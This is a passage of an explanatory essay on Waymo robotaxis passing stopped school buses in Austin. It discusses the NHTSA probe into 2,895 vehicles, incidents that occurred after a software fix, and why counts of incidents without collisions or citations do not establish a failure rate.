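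Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and School Bus Fleet reports that human drivers commit the vast majority of stop-arm violations in Austin. To compare Waymo with human drivers, an analyst would need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered. Even then, the comparison wouldn't explain why Waymo's vehicles passed stopped buses.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that there had been about two dozen incidents by January, none with a collision, and that Waymo said it was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Under the NRC's rules, the absence of a collision wouldn't count as proof of safety. The analyst would set "car passes a stopped bus" to TRUE and leave "child steps into the car's path and the car doesn't avoid the child" at its ordinary probability. If that probability were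 1 in 200, an invented figure, there would be an 89% chance of no collision in 24 passings, even though few parents would accept that risk.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the repair to 2,895 cars was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after November 2025, when Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), but a citation requires someone to notice a car passing a school bus and act on it.

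The repair may have reduced the failure rate even though most of the failures came after it. If the count covers equal numbers of school weeks before and after the repair, the weekly rate didn't fall. If it covers three times as many weeks afterwards, the weekly rate could have fallen by up to two-thirds. The rate per encounter could have fallen further if the cars were also meeting more buses each week. Without the number of encounters, nobody can calculate a failure probability for either version of the software, but the count rules out using a rate of zero for the repaired one.

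Replaying the later incidents would be more informative than refining the count. If the repaired software drives past the bus again on the recorded inputs, the repair missed part of the original fault. If it keeps the vehicle stopped, investigators should look at what the recording leaves out, starting with the remote assistants' answers.
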